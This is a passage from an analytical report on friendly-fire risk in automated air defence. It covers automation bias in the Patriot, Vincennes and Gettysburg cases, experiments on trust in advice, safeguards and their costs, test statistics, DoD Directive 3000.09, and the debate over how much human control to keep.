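That shootdown fits the contrast in that the captain decided to fire, but in most other ways it resembles the Patriot cases. The crew believed a faulty display, and the people on watch could not check it independently because they were all using the same faulty sources. The Army did not leave people out entirely either, since a Patriot operator confirmed the shot in some of the 2003 incidents, but Hawley found that crews had learned to trust the system without question.

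A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted in the CSET paper, warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and told crews to get as many other units as possible to check the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Although the procedure relied on people, under time pressure it treated the lack of a correct reply as evidence of an enemy, much as Patriot's software did in 2003. No public evidence shows that the *Gettysburg*'s crew was following the 1991 instruction.

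Giving people separate evidence and time to use it therefore seems to matter more than whether an organisation prefers people or machines. The comparison can't show which approach is safer, because it rests on a handful of shootdowns and there is no public count of how often crews correctly overruled either system.

### Ignoring a sound warning

People can also reject or overlook a machine when it is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to the CSET paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

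It isn't clear whether the crew distrusted Aegis or overlooked its correct reading. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the crew rejected the system's output, while the CSET paper, which shares an author, says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. A crew that distrusts the system needs evidence that it works, whereas one that overlooks a correct reading needs a clearer display or fewer distractions.

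The West Point researchers also tried to measure how often people reject good advice. They reported this "algorithm aversion" in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, for both cadets and the public, which would make it far more common than accepting bad advice. But the figure seems to include people who kept an answer that was already right. The cadets had 516 of these rounds, and the advice would have been correct in about 258. The researchers counted 229 as aversion. If the cadets were as accurate as they had been in practice, their first answer was wrong in only about 59 of the 258, so the cadet and the algorithm probably agreed in most of the 229.

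The same arithmetic suggests that the cadets accepted about 29 of those 59 corrections, though the numbers are too small for a firm estimate. If a trained crew ignored close to half of the correct warnings it received, an accurate aid would prevent far fewer shootdowns than its test results implied.

Some people reject a machine's advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in a military dilemma, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others doubted the robot even when they agreed with its advice. A warning that a helicopter is in the missile's path is a factual claim, so people may resist it less.

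Repeated false alarms are probably a bigger problem for a friendly-force check. Suppose, with invented figures, that one planned shot in 200 would endanger friendly forces, and that the check gives a warning for 95 per cent of these shots and for 5 per cent of safe ones. In 2,000 planned shots, it would give nine or ten correct warnings and about 100 false ones. A crew that has seen ten false warnings in a row, perhaps with real missiles approaching, may well override the eleventh warning. A more cautious check would catch a few more dangerous shots but also give more false warnings, so the crew might ignore more of the real ones.

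### Trained crews with seconds to act

None of these experiments tested an air defence crew. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures" and call for studies with people who have relevant expertise. Professional crews know their equipment, practise together and can ask other units for help. The cadets' results make it plausible that these crews would accept bad advice less often than students or online volunteers.

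Other differences probably make real crews more vulnerable. In the West Point and drone experiments, people formed their own opinion before they received advice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado first saw the jet as a missile symbol, so they had no earlier judgement to defend. Participants also received wrong advice about half the time, whereas an aid in service should rarely be wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Crews may therefore monitor a very accurate aid less closely and miss its rare mistakes.

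Time and danger also matter, but the students in the drone experiment could take as long as they liked to answer, and nobody in any of these studies was under attack. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* provides a little evidence about quick decisions. Twelve soldiers had to decide under time pressure whether to shoot, with the help of an identification aid on the rifle, and using the aid did not noticeably slow them down. However, the aid was a light, which is much quicker to read than a paragraph of text, and the written advice in the CAE and Dstl experiment distracted people from the threats they were supposed to investigate.

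The biggest uncertainty is whether the crew has anything to check the aid's answer against. The cadets followed wrong advice in only about one in 12 easy rounds, where the correct answer was visible in the picture. The researchers left the harder rounds out of this analysis because a hidden feature could make it impossible to tell whether the advice was right. Suppose an aid gives a false clear in one check in 1,000. An approver who caught nine in ten of these would reduce the rate to one in 10,000. An approver who could see only the aid's own display would have little chance of catching any, so the rate would stay close to one in 1,000.

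## Safeguards, testing and the dispute over how much to automate

Human approval is only one safeguard. Others act earlier, on the information that goes into the check, or later, on the missile itself. All of them take time or money, and several make a real attacker more likely to get through.

### Seven safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to make "hold" the default when data are missing, so that a dead connection can't produce a false clear. This also means losing some shots. If a check needs data from six sources, and each independently responds 98 per cent of the time, all six will respond in only 89 per cent of checks. The aid would then hold fire about one time in nine even with no friendly forces nearby, and an enemy who could jam one source could stop every shot. The default therefore needs a time limit, after which the aid shows the officer what is missing and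 prompts the officer to decide. The limit could be very short for a track on a ballistic path and longer for one that might be an aircraft.

A display showing which sources are working would have helped the new watch on the *Gettysburg*, who didn't know that IFF was failing. Such a display costs little to build, but with eight sources it gives the crew eight more things to read, and people soon stop looking at a panel that always shows a warning. Showing a fault only when it affects the track in question would probably be better. A crew firing over land, for example, would never see the state of the ship-position feed.

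A second source on a separate link protects against both sources failing together. It needs its own equipment and people who have practised using it. It can also be slow. A 20-second voice call takes a third of the minute available against one cruise missile, and crews have no time for it when eight arrive together. Crews can avoid this delay by requesting information in advance. If an air base reports every five minutes how many of its aircraft are still flying, crews already have the count when an unknown track appears, though it will miss any jet that has taken off since the last report.

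Safe return corridors, which the Defense Science Board wanted after 2003, protect pilots who don't know their transponders have failed. Planners have to route the corridors clear of the batteries and the paths of their missiles. The Tornado's return procedure did not do this. A corridor is also a gap in the defence, because an enemy who learns the route can fly along it. Moving the corridor every few hours makes the route harder to learn, but a pilot who took off before the change may return along the old route.

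Requiring a named officer to confirm each shot is a safeguard against launches that nobody meant to order. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" and the system fired. The officer therefore has to confirm the launch itself, for one numbered track. If each confirmation takes five seconds and eight missiles arrive together, the officer does not look at the eighth until 35 seconds have passed. The experiments on human supervisors also suggest that confirmation adds little when the officer has no separate evidence.

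During the *Gettysburg* engagement, people called for the firing to stop, but others ignored or didn't hear them. A cease-fire call has to reach whoever controls the launcher within seconds, over a reserved voice circuit or through a switch that locks the launchers. The more people who can use the switch, the more likely it is that someone will lock the launchers during a real attack. An enemy who could imitate the signal could also disarm the ship. One compromise would be a lock that lapses after 20 seconds unless a second person renews it.

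The last chance to save a friendly aircraft is to destroy the missile in flight. This works only if the missile still accepts commands, which rules out weapons such as the Stinger. Suppose the missile needs ten seconds to reach its target. If somebody takes six seconds to recognise the mistake and two to give the order, two seconds are left for the order to take effect. With margins this short, the safeguard will rescue few aircraft. The wreckage also falls on whoever is below, and if the target was hostile after all, the defenders may have no time for another shot.

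### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose an aid gives a false clear with probability *p* each time a friend is present. Its chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If no failures occur, testers commonly set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *p* to get the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

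| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | False clears this would allow in a million friendly observations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

An aid that passes 3,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. An aid with that rate would pass the test one time in 20, and over a million observations of friendly aircraft it could wrongly clear the crew to fire up to 1,000 times. Most of these errors would kill nobody, because crews don't fire at everything they are cleared to engage. But rare failures matter when there are so many chances for them. In 2003, Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 1.2 million possible observations. A test of 3,000 trials would have had roughly a 1 in 400 chance of revealing a fault that rare.

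Live tests can't supply the three million trials in the bottom row of the table. At one trial every ten minutes, day and night, that many would take 57 years. A simulator that runs one trial a second would need 35 days, so developers will rely on simulation for test runs that large.

Simulated trials are often less independent than they look. If a team runs 30 scenarios 100 times each with small changes, and the aid always does the same thing within a scenario, the team effectively has 30 trials rather than 3,000. If the aid makes no errors in those trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about 10 per cent.

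Simulations also tend to leave out the faults that mattered in real shootdowns. The Naval Postgraduate School team, for example, left network failures for later work. Suppose a link is broken in one check in 100, and the aid gives a false clear in half of those cases. Broken links would then cause 5,000 false clears in a million checks, but a simulator in which the link always works would show none of them.

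Testers can break the links on purpose, but there are many combinations of faults to test. If a system has eight sources, each of which can be working, silent, out of date or wrong, there are 65,536 combinations. Running each one 300 times would take nearly 20 million trials. Testing only single faults and pairs of faults reduces that to 82,800, which is manageable in a simulator. But on the *Gettysburg*, four sources had problems on the same night, so testing every pair would have missed that case.

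The accuracy of trained classifiers also depends on the examples that developers chose. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) illustrates this problem with two invented cases. In the first, a company trains a drone detector only on fixed-wing drones, and the detector misses a rotary-wing one at a public event. In the second, an armed force demands 85 per cent accuracy, and the manufacturer reaches it by using data from clear skies and dry ground, along with some deliberate manipulation. A hailstorm then makes the radar trigger too early, the commander fires at the wrong moment, and the base is destroyed before there is time to reload.

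One proposal is for the manufacturer to register its research design in advance, including its data and later updates, so that a buyer can see which conditions the accuracy figure covers. Manufacturers may refuse in order to protect trade secrets, as the manufacturer in the second case does. A buyer could make registration a condition of the contract, but would risk losing the most advanced product.

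Armed forces could also run an aid in the background during ordinary operations, without letting it make recommendations, and later compare its answers with the true positions of friendly aircraft. If ten units each watched 500 friendly flights a day, they would collect three million observations in 600 days, and the data would include real faults. But the observations would overlap, and peacetime traffic differs from a raid. A major software update would in effect create a new system, so strictly the count of clean trials would restart at zero.

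### What the rules require

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It has no separate rule on friendly fire, but it is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. This definition appears to cover misidentification, as in the Tornado case, where the Patriot crew meant to fire at the track on their screen but nobody intended to target a British jet. It also covers bystanders, but only where the collateral damage is "unacceptable".

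The directive requires a system to end an engagement or get more input from an operator if it can't complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. The display must give clear feedback on the system's status. The directive's list of possible failures includes human error, lost communications and jamming as well as faulty software. It also addresses the false hold, stating that reducing failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

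The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. Such weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. An air defence system is exempt from this review if it defends a crewed base or ship against sudden or mass attacks, fires at "materiel targets" and allows an operator to step in.

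Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit that description when a battery is defending a base against missiles. But the exemption depends on what the system is meant to shoot at, and both jets that Patriot destroyed in 2003 appeared on the screen as missiles. Exempt systems must still be tested realistically, and tested again after software changes. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, but it assigns one of the under secretaries to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

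The directive covers identification software built into a weapon, but it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It may therefore not cover a language model on a separate computer that an officer uses to check whether the airspace is clear, even though an error in either system could kill a friendly pilot. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points to a similar gap for AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. It adds that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

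The directive is under revision. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, so an aid that works only while every link is up would not meet that definition. The government had still not published the update in late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua relaying The Washington Post.

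Congress may add rules too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The bill would require a way for operators to stop a system, records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a database of failures and near misses. The database could be the most useful part for friendly-force checks, because without it other units may never hear of a false clear that kills nobody, as happened with the false missile tracks in Jordan before the 2003 war. The bill would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

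Allied policies use similarly broad wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, quotes a British defence policy from November 2024 that calls for "appropriate human oversight". It also quotes NATO's principles on military AI, revised in July 2024, under which "clear human responsibility shall apply". A commander could satisfy either phrase with one officer pressing a button or with a full team checking each track.

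International talks have produced no binding limit either. In September 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed a text that Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* describes as non-binding. Xinhua reported that on the last day American and Russian diplomats got negotiators to delete requirements that systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review AI-selected targets before a strike. A record number of states now support negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

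### Who answers for a false clear

Under the American directive, those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The armed services must test the system and certify that its operators know how to use it. These duties extend beyond the operator, but the directive doesn't set out how to divide the blame after a mistake.

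Janssens and Middeldorp argue that a commander can't judge in real time whether a machine-learning system is working properly. They hold the government or coalition that acquired the system responsible for preventing errors caused by bad test data. They worry that a military court might otherwise blame an officer for a fault nobody could see. They also point out that small errors can compound until nobody can identify which came first.

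Good records would make it easier to trace responsibility for a mistaken shot. The system would have to store every query and reply, the recommendation, and what was on the officer's screen at the time. If the screen showed "no answer from the neighbouring battery" and the officer fired without needing to, the officer has to explain why. If it showed "clear" because the program had treated a lost connection as an empty list, the developers and the officials who accepted the program have to explain. A commander who knew that IFF was failing and didn't tell the watch shares responsibility in either case. Investigators can't trace responsibility this way if the recorders are off, as they were in White's case.

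Approving a group of targets makes responsibility even less clear. Just Security describes a commander who sends drones against a particular tank formation, which has scattered by the time they arrive. It is unclear whether the approval still covers the separate tanks, or who is responsible if the drones hit an unlawful target. In air defence, an officer might approve fire on "the six drones from the north" just before a friendly drone joins them. Repeating the check before each shot would reduce the risk of hitting the friendly drone, but the officer would have approved fire on the group without seeing it.

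### The case for each side

One argument for more automation is that an officer with seven and a half seconds for each missile can do little more than agree with the system, and people on the base may die because of the delay. Even Hawley and the Defense Science Board accepted the need for automation against heavy missile attacks.

Their other argument, which concerns friendly forces directly, is that software can query every source for every shot and compare the missile's path with hundreds of friendly positions. It doesn't skip the eighth source because the first seven showed nothing. People sometimes skip steps, as the crew at Tower 22 did when it never assessed the approaching drone. The argument is stronger for ordinary code than for language models, which can also skip queries.

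Those who want more human control worry about repeated mistakes. A faulty rule installed in 60 batteries endangers every aircraft that fits it, while one confused officer endangers only the aircraft near one battery. The batteries' matching errors may also look like independent confirmation. Software can't take account of a helicopter that nobody reported, but a person may remember hearing it take off, or may find the picture odd and wait. In 2003, officers who waited spared the second F/A-18. The United Nations and the Red Cross go further and want bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons in general. *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026) reports that they renewed this call in August 2026.

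Each side can partly answer the other's argument. Engineers can correct a faulty rule in every battery at once, but they can't do the same for a bad habit spread across hundreds of crews. But an officer, like the automated system, won't know about an unreported helicopter without a separate source of information.

Much of the disagreement comes down to quantities that somebody could measure. Suppose an aid recommends 1,000 shots and ten of them are at friends, and that a confirming officer would stop four of those ten. The officer's delays and mistaken refusals would also let some real attackers through. With invented figures for a quiet day and a mass raid, the trade looks like this:

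| | Quiet day | Mass raid |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft saved by the officer | 4 | 4 |
| Share of real attackers let through | 1% | 10% |
| Number of real attackers let through | About 10 | 99 |
| How much worse losing a friend must be for confirmation to pay | 2.5 times | 25 times |

Two people who agree on everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one pictures the quiet day and the other the raid. The answer also depends on what evidence the officer has. An officer with an independent source might stop eight of the ten, which would halve both figures in the bottom row. If the officer has only the aid's display, they might stop none, and confirmation would only add delay.

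Few of these quantities are public, and there seem to be no published false-clear rates for aids working with broken links. Tests cannot settle how much worse it is to kill a friendly pilot than to let a missile through, so the two sides could disagree even if they had all of these figures.
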